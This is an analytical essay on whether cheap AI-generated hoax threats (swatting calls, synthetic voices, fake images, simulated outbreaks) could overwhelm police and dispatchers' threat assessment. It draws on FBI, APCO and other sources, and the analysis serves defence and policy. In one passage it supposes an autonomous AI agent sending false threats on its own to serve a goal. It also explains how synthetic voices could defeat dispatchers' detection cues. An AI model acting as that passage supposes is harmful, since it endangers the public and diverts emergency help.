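# Cheap AI-generated hoax threats and the capacity to assess real ones

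## What a hoax threat is and how one is assessed

A hoax threat is a threat or report of grave harm that its sender knows to be false. In October 1970 the mayor of Orlando, Florida, found a note on his windshield. The writer claimed to have hidden a nuclear bomb in the city and demanded money (a million dollars, according to Gizmodo) and safe passage out of the country. According to Cameron Reed's article for the American Physical Society, based on a 2012 talk, the police had to take the threat seriously, and they traced it to a 14-year-old boy.

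Hoaxers can now use a language model to write a threatening letter in seconds, a speech model to read it aloud in a frightened voice, and an image model to produce a photograph of the supposed bomb. Someone still has to decide whether the threat is real and what response it deserves. This work is called threat assessment. Police forces and schools do it, as do emergency communications centres, which answer emergency calls and send responders (911 centres in the United States).

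### Hoaxes, bluffs and honest mistakes

A false alarm is any alarm that proves unfounded, and most false alarms involve no lie. MHCLG, the British local government ministry, defines three categories of false alarm in its *Fire statistics definitions* for England's fire data. A false alarm is "malicious" only if the caller wanted the fire service to attend an incident that did not exist, and "good intent" if the caller believed there was a fire. The third category covers alarms and firefighting equipment that go off in error.

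Hoaxers caused 5,885 of England's 251,852 fire false alarms in 2024, a little over 2 per cent, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *Fire and rescue services in England attend 600,000 incidents*. Equipment caused 179,735 and honest callers 66,232. A large number of false alarms may therefore be a poor guide to the number of hoaxes. Hoaxes and honest mistakes also need different remedies. A heavy penalty might deter a hoaxer, but the same penalty for an honest report would silence people who will sometimes be right.

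A bluff, by contrast, is a threat that someone makes in the hope of getting something, without intending to carry it out. The bluffer may well have the weapon, as when a government with nuclear warheads hints at a war it has no plan to start. The Orlando boy was bluffing too, but he had no weapon, so his note was also a hoax.

American federal law narrows the idea further. The U.S. Code's *False information and hoaxes* (2010) makes it a crime to convey false information about certain grave offences, including attacks with weapons, but only in circumstances where someone might reasonably believe it. A court can apply that test afterwards, but British police don't want people who receive threats to apply it themselves. ProtectUK's *Procedures for handling bomb threats*, police guidance for businesses and venues, tells recipients to report every bomb threat to the police, however ridiculous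 it seems.

Threats reach that queue by many routes. Some come by letter or email, and one email can go to hundreds of schools at once. Others are phone calls, including swatting, a false emergency report made to bring armed police to a chosen place. Extortionists tend to send what Mary Ellen O'Toole of the FBI calls a conditional threat in *The School Shooter* (2000), such as a warning that a bomb will go off unless the victim pays. Some groups publish their threats. JCAT's *Evaluating and Responding to Violent Extremist Hoax Threats* (2024), a guide from a joint team of American counterterrorism agencies, describes a pro-ISIS media outlet that put out dozens of videos and images urging attacks on the 2018 football World Cup, some showing drones bombing crowded stadiums.

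### What an assessor asks

According to O'Toole, assessing a threat means asking how credible and serious it is, and whether the person behind it appears to have the resources, intent and motivation to carry it out. Reed writes that assessors in the American programme that screens nuclear extortion threats look at "behavioral resolve, technical feasibility, and operational practicality". They ask whether the sender means it, whether the sender could build or obtain the device, and whether the plan would work.

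One of O'Toole's examples shows how these questions come apart. A high school student writes that he will detonate hundreds of pounds of plutonium in the school auditorium tomorrow at lunch. He has named the time, the place and the weapon, and he may be sincerely furious. But plutonium is nearly impossible to get, and a nuclear explosion needs complex equipment that no student has. The threat fails on feasibility, and the assessor needn't settle what the boy feels. (Feelings are a poor guide in any case. O'Toole reports that nobody has established a correlation between the emotional intensity of a threat and the risk that its sender will act.)

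The most useful evidence concerns the sender, but most threats in the experience of O'Toole's unit came anonymously or under a false name. Until investigators identify the sender, they have only the text or the voice to assess, so they examine it for detail. O'Toole's rule is that a more direct and detailed threat is generally more serious, because specifics suggest that the sender has thought, planned and perhaps begun to prepare, while vagueness suggests someone who is only venting.

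That rule came out of the unit's casework, and O'Toole asked for more empirical research on school threats. It also assumes that detail takes effort, which she had no reason to spell out in 2000. A person who could describe the building's side entrance and the principal's morning routine had probably gone and looked. Someone with a language model and the school's website can now include both in a letter without visiting the school. Detail is still useful to the assessor when the sender could only have learned it by being there. Other detail is now closer to cheap talk, meaning a message that takes its sender no effort whether it is true or false.

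This makes corroboration more important, meaning evidence for the claim from a source the sender does not control. ProtectUK's questions for a venue manager are mostly about such evidence. They include whether a bomb is visible at the place the caller named, whether anyone has reported suspicious behaviour there, and what the cameras show. The FBI said in a 2026 public notice on swatting that a real shooting or explosion generally brings several calls to the emergency line, because many people see and hear it, while a swatter's call tends to be the only one.

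Both organisations also list cues about the call itself. The FBI warns of callers who mispronounce local street names, stay oddly calm, seem to read from a script, or change their answers when someone repeats a question. JCAT suggests listening for background noise that doesn't fit the story and checking whether other targets have received the same wording and whether an image has appeared before. The FBI advises people to weigh these signs together and in context. This is sensible because a real witness in shock may also sound flat or contradict herself.

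### The two errors, and the base rate

An assessor can go wrong by responding to a hoax or by dismissing a real threat (a miss). A miss may lead to many deaths, while responding to a hoax usually takes up some hours of police time and frightens people for a morning, so emergency services accept many wasted responses to avoid one miss. Describing a year of hoax threats against schools and colleges across the country, the University of Washington police say that police had to treat each threat as real until they determined otherwise.

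A simple calculation shows why this is reasonable. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *C* the cost of responding and *L* the loss if a real threat goes unanswered. If a response would prevent the loss, responding is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. For example, if a response costs $50,000 and an unanswered attack would cost $100 million, responding is worthwhile whenever the chance that the threat is real is greater than 1 in 2,000.

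The sum treats *C* as fixed, but it varies. Wasted responses do harm of their own. The FBI notes that swatting pulls emergency staff away from real emergencies and can end in injuries or deaths. ProtectUK warns that an evacuation may move people closer to the danger if the threat was imprecise or an attacker with a vehicle or a knife is waiting outside. Each response also leaves fewer crews available, so *C* is higher for the tenth hoax of an evening than for the first.

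Hoaxes may also make the public complacent over time. Carnegie Endowment (2026), in a paper on state leaders' nuclear threats, argues that when people inflate threats and the feared acts never come, the public may grow used to it and fail to prepare when the danger is real. School bomb threats are very different from the government signals the paper covers, but the same worry applies to them.

The likelihood that a threat is real depends first on the base rate, the share of all threats received that are real. This rate varies widely between kinds of alarm. England's fire services attended 165,697 fires in the year to June 2025, according to the government's *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending June 2025*. They also attend roughly a quarter of a million false alarms a year, so a crew sent to a reported fire finds one about two times in five. ProtectUK says only that the "vast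 majority" of bomb threats are hoaxes. Reed counts some 350 nuclear extortion threats in the United States since 1970, virtually all of them hoaxes.

When the base rate is that low, most of the cases that even a good test flags are false positives. O'Toole calls this "simple statistical logic" in explaining why nobody can reliably pick out the rare future school shooter from the many students who show the same warning signs. The same logic applies to threatening messages. Suppose 10,000 threats arrive in a year and ten are real. Assessors have a test, such as whether a threat includes convincing detail, that flags nine of the ten real threats and only 5 per cent of the hoaxes. The test therefore flags about 500 hoaxes along with the nine real threats, and misses one real threat.

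If hoaxers send ten times as many messages of the same quality, the nine real threats sit among about 5,000 hoaxes. If the hoaxes also improve so that half of them pass, the nine sit among about 50,000. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the figures only illustrate how the effects of volume and quality multiply. The number of real threats stays the same, but the chance that any one message is real falls so far that a rule of responding to everything may no longer make sense or be possible to follow.

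### A cheap message and an expensive reply

Since long before AI, threats have been easy to send and a heavy burden on whoever receives them. JCAT describes hoax threats as "low-cost, low-risk tactics" that can drain public safety resources. In one of its examples, a leader of the extremist group Atomwaffen Division carried out more than 130 swatting attacks in 2018 and 2019. He was sentenced to 41 months in prison, or fewer than ten days per attack.

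In April 2024 a minor from a European country posted threats against mosques in Oslo during Ramadan. The Norwegian police, who did not then routinely carry guns, armed themselves nationwide and kept more officers at the city's mosques until the end of the month, even though they had quickly determined that the threat was not credible. A fast and correct assessment therefore did not eliminate the expense of responding. Frightened people wanted protection, and a police chief who has privately concluded that a threat is a hoax may still be unwilling to risk a congregation's safety on that conclusion.

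AI further reduces the effort of sending a hoax threat, which was already low, and people disagree about how much the remaining reduction matters. Most plainly, one person with a script and a language model can send thousands of threats and word each one differently, which weakens JCAT's advice to look for the same language in messages to many targets. In an early case, a swatter known as Torswats used a computer-generated voice for a campaign that Vice put at dozens and potentially hundreds of threats. The voice sounded very consistent from call to call, which made the calls easier to link, but a hoaxer today can use a new voice for each one.

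Fake evidence can make a hoax threat more plausible. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, argued that a dispatcher could not easily dismiss a false report of a school attack if it came with realistic sound and video, and that anyone could generate the audio for a swatting call at no cost. It based this on what the tools allowed, not on any test of dispatchers. People who run emergency centres share the concern. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine for call centres, lists synthetic voices and manipulated images of incidents as a new category of threat to emergency centres. In a 2026 survey by APCO, an American association of emergency communications staff, most of the centres that replied had handled swatting within the past year, and respondents named synthetic or recorded audio among their difficulties.

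AI's ability to hold a live conversation may matter most. Several of the FBI's cues work because a swatter who is playing a recording, or who has a story with few details, cannot answer questions such as what his full name is and where he is now. A voice model with access to a map of the town would not stumble over the street names, and it could sob convincingly while it answered. It could also place six calls in six voices. These would look like the several witnesses that the FBI tells people to expect in a real emergency, but they would not corroborate each other because a single sender controls them all.

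It is hard to say how often hoaxes use AI, because victims can't tell. In Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025), a Kansas City police spokesman said of extortion calls with cloned voices that all of the scams could be using AI, but no victim had ever reported knowing that one did. Low counts of AI hoaxes are therefore weak evidence that they are rare, and there is also little basis for confident claims of a surge.

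Hoax threats can come from many kinds of sender. Some are pranksters, like the boy in Orlando, and others do it for money. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 524* records that Torswats reportedly offered swatting as a paid service. Extortionists want a ransom. Extremists want to spread fear and, in the Oslo case, probably also wanted to waste police time. A state might want to tie up a rival's police for a day. The most speculative sender is an autonomous AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little human supervision. It might send threats because someone had set it to, or because a false alarm served a goal it was pursuing. It would not get bored, and the prospect of 41 months in prison might not deter it.

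These senders only need each message to be credible enough that somebody must check it, even if it isn't believed for long. The people who check these messages also have to notice real threats. If hoaxes become far more numerous and convincing, would the real threats be lost among them?

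## The view that AI hoaxes will overwhelm threat assessment

Some people who work in public safety expect AI-generated hoaxes to overwhelm threat assessment. They argue that police and dispatchers have to treat a report of grave harm as real until they know otherwise, but the number of people who can check these reports stays roughly the same from month to month. AI lets hoaxers send more threats and makes each one harder to dismiss. As a result, these people expect staff to spend more and more of their time checking hoaxes, and people with real emergencies to wait longer for help.

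Different sources make different parts of this argument. The FBI warns that hoaxes draw responders away from real emergencies, but its public notices on swatting don't mention AI. Dispatchers describe AI voices and short staffing. In 2023, Canadian intelligence analysts tried to explain why extremists would adopt AI hoaxes.

### Why extremists might send more hoaxes

On 22 May 2023, an image of dark smoke near the Pentagon appeared on social media, and share prices fell briefly before officials confirmed there was no emergency. By the end of the month, Canada's Integrated Terrorism Assessment Centre, a federal body staffed from the security and intelligence community, had written a report on deepfakes and terrorist hoaxes. The report became public that December, when Global News quoted from it in *Extremists certain to use deepfake to carry out attacks in coming year* (2023).

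The Centre reasoned that extremists with "limited capabilities" are more likely to use hoaxes than those who can mount an attack, and that deepfakes give the less capable group an effective tactic. According to the summary in Public Safety Canada's *Question Period Note* (2023), a briefing for the minister, the Centre expected successful deepfake hoaxes to persuade more extremists that a hoax can make up for their inability to attack. They might then compete to cause bigger effects, such as economic harm. Members of the public who believed the images were real would share them and add to the security services' workload. The Centre concluded that deepfakes would make violent extremist threats harder to "respond to, prioritize and investigate".

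If the people who turn to hoaxes are mostly people who can't attack, then nearly all of the extra threats are false. Assessors would have more threats to review, and a smaller share of them would be real.

All of this was a forecast made early in the technology's history. The Centre also predicted that somebody would "almost certainly" make deepfake images of Canadian interests within a year. Global News offered an example from that autumn, in which a foreign operation, probably Chinese, posted videos questioning the ethics of Canadian members of parliament. The videos are evidence that people will make deepfakes for political ends, but hardly evidence about hoax threats, because they were a smear campaign and no police force had to respond.

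The same body, now called the Integrated Threat Assessment Centre, returned to the subject after the American election of November 2024 with *Hoax Threats*, a guide for candidates and first responders. *Hoax Threats* calls hoaxes against a Canadian general election "a realistic possibility" and says that easy AI tools significantly lower the barriers to making deceptive audio, images and video. Its examples are bomb hoaxes against polling stations in five American states on election day, which appeared to come from Russia, and others against polling stations in Britain and Germany where Moldovans were voting from abroad. The guide doesn't suggest that AI played a part in either case.

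They also say that bomb threats at Canadian federal sites are infrequent and "rarely cause significant disruptions". A threat is more disruptive, they add, if the hoaxer has also left an inert device in the building, or if a forgotten bag could pass for one. A language model can't plant an object. If the Canadian experience is typical, a bare message is often fairly easy to deal with, and the Centre's worry in 2023 depends on fake images and sound having some of the same effect as a planted object.

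### The duty to respond

American dispatchers have less room for calm, because of the duty to treat each call as real. Mo Canady of the National Association of School Resource Officers stressed it to the reporters of Axios' *School shooter hoaxes will only get worse, experts say*. In the Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026), the fullest statement of the dispatchers' case, the same rule appears as a "no-fail" mandate. (The Alliance shares information about threats among emergency services. Motorola Solutions, which sells call-handling systems to emergency centres, set it up.)

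The Alliance describes how the mandate affects a dispatcher. The caller's number may be false, and there may be gunfire and screaming on the line. The dispatcher could try to establish whether any of it is genuine, but if it is, people may be dying while she checks, so she sends armed officers. The Alliance presents this as a pragmatic choice, and it is hard to fault given the relative harm of responding to a hoax and delaying help in a real attack.

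Police and dispatchers do work under such a duty, as is well documented, but it leaves them more discretion than the phrase "no-fail" suggests. Someone has to go, but the dispatcher's first judgement affects whether the officers arrive with weapons drawn or approach cautiously. The Alliance itself wants centres to arrange in advance for a dispatcher to ring a school administrator and find out what is happening in the building before a heavily armed team sets off. A centre that can do this still responds to every call, but each hoax causes less disruption.

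There is less evidence on staffing. The Alliance writes of "severe, long-term staffing and retention challenges" in emergency centres but gives no vacancy figures. It does say that when calls stack up at short-staffed centres, dispatchers move to the next one without recording the technical details of the last. A swatter can then target five neighbouring counties with the same false number, and nobody connects the calls until police are at the scene. If that is right, overload also makes the next hoax harder to recognise, because the records that would have exposed it don't exist.

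### What dispatchers reported in 2026

The best evidence from dispatchers is APCO's swatting survey, which it ran with the Alliance from 4 December 2025 to 30 January 2026. They sent it to APCO's members and industry contacts and received 766 responses. One question was how many swatting incidents each respondent's centre had handled in the past year.

| Swatting incidents in the past year | Respondents | Share |
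|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 8% |
| 1 to 5 | 473 | 62% |
| 6 to 10 | 100 | 13% |
| More than 10 | 68 | 9% |
| Centre could not track the number | 60 | 8% |

In total, 641 respondents, or 84 per cent, had dealt with at least one swatting incident. Taking the lowest number in each band gives a minimum of 1,821 incidents, which means armed police were sent to a lot of places where nothing had happened. Swatting is now a routine part of the job in most of these centres, but there were not many incidents per centre. A respondent in the largest group saw at most one every ten weeks, among all the other calls the centre took.

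The Alliance also reports 262 "instances" in which dispatchers heard AI-generated voices. Its other figures are numbers of respondents, so this is probably the number who said they had heard such a voice at least once. They identified these voices by a robotic tone, flat delivery or odd phrasing. The count may therefore include some human callers who sounded flat, and it excludes any AI-generated voice that dispatchers took for human.

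Press reports of the survey have given a figure of about 14 per cent for AI-enabled attacks, but 262 out of 766 is 34 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the two percentages have different denominators. Respondents could evidently name several difficulties, since the counts for AI voices and just two others, 549 and 466, add up to 1,277, more than the 766 respondents. If there were about 1,870 answers in total, AI voices would make up 14 per cent of them even though a third of respondents had met one. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but if it is correct, neither percentage is the share of swatting calls that used AI, which would be the more useful figure.

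No outside body is in a position to supply complete figures on swatting. In the survey, 277 respondents said that no central authority or outside agency tracks their centre's swatting data. After an incident, 598 report it to local investigators, but only 152 notify the FBI and 99 their state's homeland security team. The FBI told Axios that it compiles swatting reports centrally to follow trends, but the survey suggests that most centres don't send it any. Centres also file the incidents under different headings, such as "false alarm" or "misuse of emergency lines", so even someone with access to all the logs would struggle to add them up. A total of 445 respondents wanted a single national database.

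The survey has the usual weaknesses of voluntary self-reporting. Dispatchers who had dealt with a hoax had more reason to answer than those who hadn't, and respondents had no common definition of swatting. APCO International's *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting and Its Impact on Emergency Response* (2026) describes the 766 respondents as individual professionals, so if two of them worked at the same centre, their incidents count twice. However, the 60 who couldn't track the number of incidents had presumably handled some, so the true share of affected centres could be higher than 84 per cent.

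For the argument about AI, the survey's most serious limit is that it was conducted only once. The Alliance describes a "statistical surge" in swatting and a trend that has moved beyond local mischief, but it acknowledges in its methods that the survey can't measure change over time. The dispatchers' answers show that swatting is common. We would need a second survey, or an older one for comparison, to tell whether it is more common than it was before cheap synthetic voices.

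### More calls, and more convincing ones

The case that hoaxes are increasing therefore rests on particular campaigns. In August 2025, as students returned to campus, hoaxers tricked roughly a dozen American colleges and universities into sending active-shooter alerts. A group called Purgatory claimed responsibility for several of the hoaxes, including those at Villanova University and the University of Colorado Boulder, but Axios could not verify the claim. The Alliance states as fact that Purgatory hit ten major universities at once, but the Center for Internet Security and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, whose intelligence report it cites, call the group "very likely" responsible.

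A small group had caused lockdowns in several states within days. Each university and police force treated the calls as a local emergency and had to assess them on its own. People who talk about threat assessment being overwhelmed have this sort of episode in mind, and it didn't require very advanced technology. Neither Axios nor the Alliance describes AI voices in the Purgatory calls, though Axios says that such voices are among the things that make hoaxers in general harder to identify.

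Several public safety officials told Axios that such campaigns would get worse, partly because the callers are often abroad. Mark Reddish, a firefighter who had worked for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, pointed out that a police agency finds it hard to justify a costly investigation if the suspect turns out to live outside its jurisdiction. That seems a good reason to expect little deterrence. Prices may not deter anyone either, since groups sell swatting attacks to order for modest sums. But Canady, who also expected more hoaxes that autumn, compared them to bomb threats, which have had "peaks and valleys" over the decades. The FBI likewise likened the 2025 calls to a spate in the school year 2022–23, and in the first few months a temporary rise looks the same as a lasting one.

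The Alliance counts more than 850 verified swatting calls to American schools in the 2023–24 school year, and more than 50 swatting incidents against members of Congress around the 2024 election. It also lists cases from 2026: a caller who said he had just shot his wife, at the address of a games company employee who had been swatted before; a man who told an elementary school that he had put bombs in the bins, the bushes and the ceiling; and another who threatened a middle school with a rifle "because that is what we do". These are all recognisably the old form of the crime, in which a person phones in a false report.

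In March 2026, a caller with an AI-generated voice told a police dispatcher that a bomb would go off unless someone paid $10,000, and refused to give any personal information. The Alliance, which cites a suspicious activity report by a Californian intelligence centre, mentions no actual bomb. The case shows that AI-voiced extortion of the police does happen, but it is weak evidence that AI makes hoaxes more realistic. Someone identified the voice as artificial, and refusing to answer personal questions is already on the FBI's list of signs of a hoax. The artificial voice seems to have hidden the caller's identity without making the story more believable.

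The Alliance ranks background recordings as "far more dangerous" than AI voices. A dispatcher can be suspicious of a caller's tone, but it is much harder to stay suspicious while hearing automatic gunfire, screams and someone reloading. Anyone with a sound-effects library could have played such a recording over the phone twenty years ago. AI can produce sounds to fit a particular story, and it could perhaps make them respond to the dispatcher's questions, which a fixed recording can't do. That added realism is plausible, but the dispatchers' own evidence mostly concerns cruder methods that already work.

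Dispatchers who had practised on swatting scenarios said in the survey that they felt more confident about spotting the signs. This is somewhat encouraging, but nobody tested whether they were right more often. A dispatcher trained on robotic voices might feel confident and still mistake a realistic synthetic voice for a real caller.

The FBI's *Threat Actors Use "Swatting" to Target Victims Nationwide* (April 2025) described swatting chiefly as a way to harass or take revenge on a victim, and said that an incident might be isolated or part of a larger effort. By August 2026 the FBI was reporting a shift towards schools, hospitals, places of worship, transport hubs and government buildings, with callers targeting many places at once in a coordinated effort to disrupt them or spread fear. The FBI attributes none of this to AI. Private homes were still the most common target in the Alliance's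 survey, so these sites presumably make up a growing share of targets rather than most of them. The shift adds to police workload because a hoax at a hospital takes many more officers than a hoax at a house.

### How a hoax delays a real emergency

The Alliance agrees with the FBI that hoaxes take help away from people who need it, and explains how one call can do this. After a reported school shooting, police forces from the surrounding area come to help and fill the radio channels as they coordinate. Hundreds of terrified parents may also ring the emergency centre in good faith.

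Queueing theory shows why a system can seem to be managing and then quite suddenly not be. Imagine a single dispatcher whose calls take six minutes on average, so that she can handle ten an hour. In the simplest textbook model, in which calls arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait in hours is

λ / (μ(μ − λ)),

where μ is the ten calls an hour that she can handle and λ is the number that come in. With five calls an hour, callers wait six minutes on average. With eight they wait 24 minutes, and with nine they wait 54. The ninth call adds more waiting than the three before it put together. A centre that is already short of staff is somewhere on the steep part of that curve, and a modest number of hoaxes could push it a long way up.

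Real centres have several dispatchers and can pass calls to neighbouring centres. They also take the most urgent calls first, so they handle a heart attack before a complaint about a party. This triage is poor protection against swatting, because the hoaxer reports a shooting, a bomb or a hostage, and dispatchers then handle the false call before the heart attack.

Most of the American centres in the survey get one to five swatting calls a year, which add practically nothing to their average load. The damage comes in bursts, when one call takes up most of a town's police for an afternoon. If AI multiplied the number of hoaxes by ten, a centre that now gets five a year would get about one a week, which would be miserable and expensive but probably bearable. Centres that now get more than ten would get at least two a week. At a hundred times today's number, even the typical centre would get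 a false report of a massacre every few days, and many would get one daily. It is hard to believe that the present way of responding would survive that. Most centres would therefore be overwhelmed only by a very large increase or by a campaign that bunches its calls together, as happened in August 2025.

None of these organisations cites a case in which a specific hoax delayed help for a real emergency and someone suffered as a result. Such cases have probably occurred, but the whole argument depends on the harm from these delays, which the FBI and the Alliance have so far asserted without measuring. Emergency centres log the time of every call and arrival, so a researcher could compare response times to heart attacks and fires during large hoaxes with those on ordinary days.

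The harm to the targets is better documented. From press reports from 2022 to 2024, the Integrated Threat Assessment Centre counts at least two deaths in the United States directly caused by swatting. Police shot one victim, and their arrival caused the other to have a heart attack. Both died because officers responded to a hoax, which could happen just as easily in a town with plenty of police.

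### A fake outbreak

Other warnings concern a single hoax convincing enough to overwhelm a government on its own. In a 2025 article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *AI and terrorism*, an outbreak specialist accepts that AI might one day help someone make a new pathogen. The specialist is more afraid that a "rogue actor" could use existing AI tools to simulate a bioterrorist attack, and that the simulation alone might destabilise a region or the world.

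A disease is a good subject for a hoax because the claim is hard to disprove. When police reach a school and find children eating lunch, they can tell within minutes that a report of a shooting was false. They can't dismiss a claim that someone has released a virus as quickly, because people infected with a real one might also feel well for days. Health officials could test for it, but negative results from one hospital wouldn't rule out a release in the next city. In the meantime, people with ordinary coughs would see the fake videos of dying patients and go to their doctors, and clinics would fill up much as they would in a real epidemic.

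The specialist wants health and security agencies to rehearse for this. They already hold exercises for suspected bioterrorism, and could use them to practise checking whether audio and video are genuine and to decide what standard of evidence they will require. The specialist also asks for training, for technology to authenticate media, and for laws that make the creators and distributors of deepfakes liable. The exercises look like the best of these proposals, since they would cost little and would be useful even if the threat never came. Even with authentication technology, showing that a video is fake wouldn't show that there is no pathogen, because someone who had a real one might advertise it with invented footage.

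A biosecurity paper from the Hoover Institution (2025) describes a similar "falsified digital attack", in which no virus ever exists. The worry is that someone could use the supposed attack to justify sanctions or military action. A police dispatcher who doubts a call can expect her superiors to want the truth, but an analyst who doubts evidence of a biological attack may be working for a government that has already decided how it wants to respond.

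Neither warning cites a case of someone faking an epidemic this way, so both are forecasts. The nearest real events come from wars and border crises. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) describes the standoff between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when fabricated footage of strikes filled social media along with a fake recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. India's government could check claims about Pakistan's forces against its own satellites, but journalists and the public had mainly social media, where AI-made satellite images were also circulating. In other recent conflicts, official government channels have posted AI-made falsehoods, some on purpose.

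## The view that AI changes little because hoaxes were already almost free

Emergency centres can be short of staff, and hoaxes can delay help for people who need it, even if AI makes neither problem much worse. A sceptic would point out that anyone who wanted to send a hoax threat in 2015 could do so. A letter took a stamp and perhaps some white powder, and an email was free. Someone who couldn't make a convincing phone call could pay somebody else to make it. Most people sent no threats because they didn't want to or were afraid of prison, and a language model doesn't change either reason.

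### The hoaxer's sums

Let *m* be the cost of making one threat, including the sender's time. Let *q* be the chance that police catch the sender, and *F* the penalty, measured as the amount he would pay to avoid it. The expected cost of a hoax is

*m* + *q* × *F*,

and a person sends one if the money, revenge or amusement he expects from it is worth more to him than that.

Police make few arrests relative to the number of threats they receive. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation, in *Bomb Threat Calls to Various Airlines Across the Country* (2025), counted 728 hoax threats to airlines in 2024 and 13 arrests, one for every 56 threats. Suppose that *q* is 1 in 50, that sending a threat takes $10 worth of the sender's time, and that the sender would pay $50,000 to stay out of prison. Suppose also that 1,000 people have some wish to send a hoax, and that the value they place on it is spread evenly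 between $0 and $2,000. All these figures except the rough arrest rate are invented, but they show which term matters.

| Case | Cost of making it | Chance of arrest | Penalty | Expected cost | Senders out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10 | 1 in 50 | $50,000 | $1,010 | 495 |
| AI makes the threat | $0.10 | 1 in 50 | $50,000 | $1,000.10 | 500 |
| Arrest half as likely | $10 | 1 in 100 | $50,000 | $510 | 745 |
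| Penalty doubled | $10 | 1 in 50 | $100,000 | $2,010 | 0 |
| Police can hardly reach the sender | $10 | 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | $10.50 | 995 |
| Police can hardly reach the sender, who uses AI | $0.10 | 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | $0.60 | 1,000 |

Making the threat a hundred times cheaper adds five hoaxers, while halving the chance of arrest adds 250. If a war or a craze doubled the number of people who wanted to send a hoax, the number who sent one would also double.

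A sender beyond the reach of the police is a harder case for the sceptic, because AI cuts his expected cost by 94 per cent. Even so, only five more people send a threat, since nearly everyone who wanted to was already doing it. (This depends on the even spread. If the world contains a great many people to whom a hoax is worth a dollar or two, AI would bring them in, and nobody knows how many such people there are.)

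AI has a larger effect on how many threats each person can send. Someone with $1,000 worth of time and money, and little fear of arrest, could make about 95 threats at the old cost and nearly 1,700 at the new one. So the sceptic may well be right that AI will create few new hoaxers, yet underestimate the increase in hoaxes.

### What hoaxes sold for

Hoaxers have sold their services for years, and the prices were low before AI. According to WHDH's *Docs*, an Associated Press report on American court documents, a seller on the online black market AlphaBay offered to email a bomb threat to a school for $30 and charged extra to frame someone else. In 2023 Vice found the swatter Torswats charging $75 to close a school and $50 for a visit in which police would handcuff the victim and search the house, with a discount for returning customers.

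AI may let an unskilled person make a convincing threat, but an unskilled person could already pay someone $50 to make one, which partly supports the sceptic's view. One of Torswats' alleged customers was a 16-year-old boy.

But the same prices cast doubt on the claim that fear of arrest keeps the number of hoaxes down. A seller who makes a call for $50 must value his time and risk together at less than $50, unless he enjoys the work enough to make up the difference. If he would pay $50,000 to avoid prison, he must think the chance of arrest is below 1 in 1,000. The threat of prison seems to have little effect on the people who make many hoaxes.

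In 2026 the Public Safety Threat Alliance still put the average price of swatting at $50 to $75. If AI had made swatting much cheaper to supply, sellers might have undercut each other by now. This is weak evidence, since the Alliance may be repeating the old price list.

### Calls made one at a time

Waves of hoaxes that came before AI, or without any obvious help from it, are a better test. In 2016 and 2017, one Israeli-American teenager made about 2,000 hoax threats by phone and email, according to The Algemeiner's *US-Israeli Man Sentenced in Israel Over Global Bomb Threats* (2018). He made 142 of them in calls to airports and airlines, which led pilots to make emergency landings and air forces to scramble fighter planes. He earned about $240,000 in bitcoin by selling threats.

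Many of his calls went to Jewish community centres. By late March 2017 the Anti-Defamation League had counted more than 150 threats against Jewish centres and day schools in 37 American states and two Canadian provinces since 9 January, as MPR News reported in *Israel arrests hacker linked to threats on U.S. Jewish centers* (2017). Staff evacuated or locked down many of the buildings. Police searched each site to establish that there was no bomb.

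He did all this with ordinary tools. The Justice Department's *U.S./Israeli Man Charged In Connection With Threats To Jewish Community Centers* lists voice alteration, proxy servers and false caller IDs among the ways he allegedly hid his identity. Israeli police arrested him that March, and a Tel Aviv court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. Norway extradited him to the United States in June 2026, according to the Justice Department's *U.S.–Israeli Citizen Extradited from Norway Is Arraigned in Orlando on Indictment*. American prosecutors name him as Michael Kadar, and their charges remain unproven.

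Alan Filion of California made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, or about five a week. He did it "for both profit and recreation", according to the Justice Department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. Officers sometimes entered homes with their weapons drawn and detained the people inside. In one 24-hour period he made dozens of calls, trying to target a school in every county of Washington state, according to Longreads, which identifies him as Torswats. Police had to respond to each call to find out that it was false.

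Filion's campaign is a weaker test of this view than Kadar's, because he may have used AI. Vice reviewed 35 recordings and heard a synthesised voice in all but two. Filion could change what the voice said almost immediately when an operator asked where he was or what had happened. Vice couldn't tell whether the voice came from an AI tool or an older speech program, but in either case one person was choosing the answers, one call at a time.

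As a sceptic would point out, these two campaigns show that a determined teenager could cause disruption across a continent with the tools already on sale, but both were limited by the hours in a day. By the American authorities' count, Kadar made 245 calls from January to March 2017, or only three or four a day.

### Messages sent in bulk

Email doesn't have that limit. On 13 December 2018, organisations in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand received emails claiming there was a bomb in the building and demanding $20,000 in bitcoin. The hoax shut down dozens of schools, businesses and government buildings (KrebsOnSecurity, 2019). There is no good count of the emails, but most of those in a sample held by Digital Shadows, a security company, were sent within 15 minutes.

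Cisco Talos, another security group, traced the emails to spammers who had been running "sextortion" scams, in which the sender claims to have a compromising video of the recipient. Only two of the 17 bitcoin addresses Talos found in the bomb emails had received any money, and each payment was under a dollar. *Wave of Bomb Threats Linked to Group of Spammers* (Security Today, 2018) reports that by the next day the FBI, police and news organisations had told people to ignore the threats, and the spammers had stopped sending them. The spammers threatened to throw acid at people instead. Investigators in several countries looked for them but apparently made no arrests.

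This episode supports the sceptic's view. Sending another thousand bomb emails would have taken the spammers almost no effort, but they gave up because nobody paid. The difficult part had been getting the emails delivered. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the campaign relied on a weakness at the domain company GoDaddy, which let spammers hijack web domains belonging to trusted companies. A language model can write a better threat, but the email would still have to get past spam filters.

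Sextortion fits this view less well. When Cisco Talos examined it again in 2019, it found that one group had sent over a million emails even though profits had fallen sharply. When another message is nearly free and arrest is unlikely, even a very poor return is enough to keep someone sending. Low cost does increase volume in this case, although the cost was low long before generative AI.

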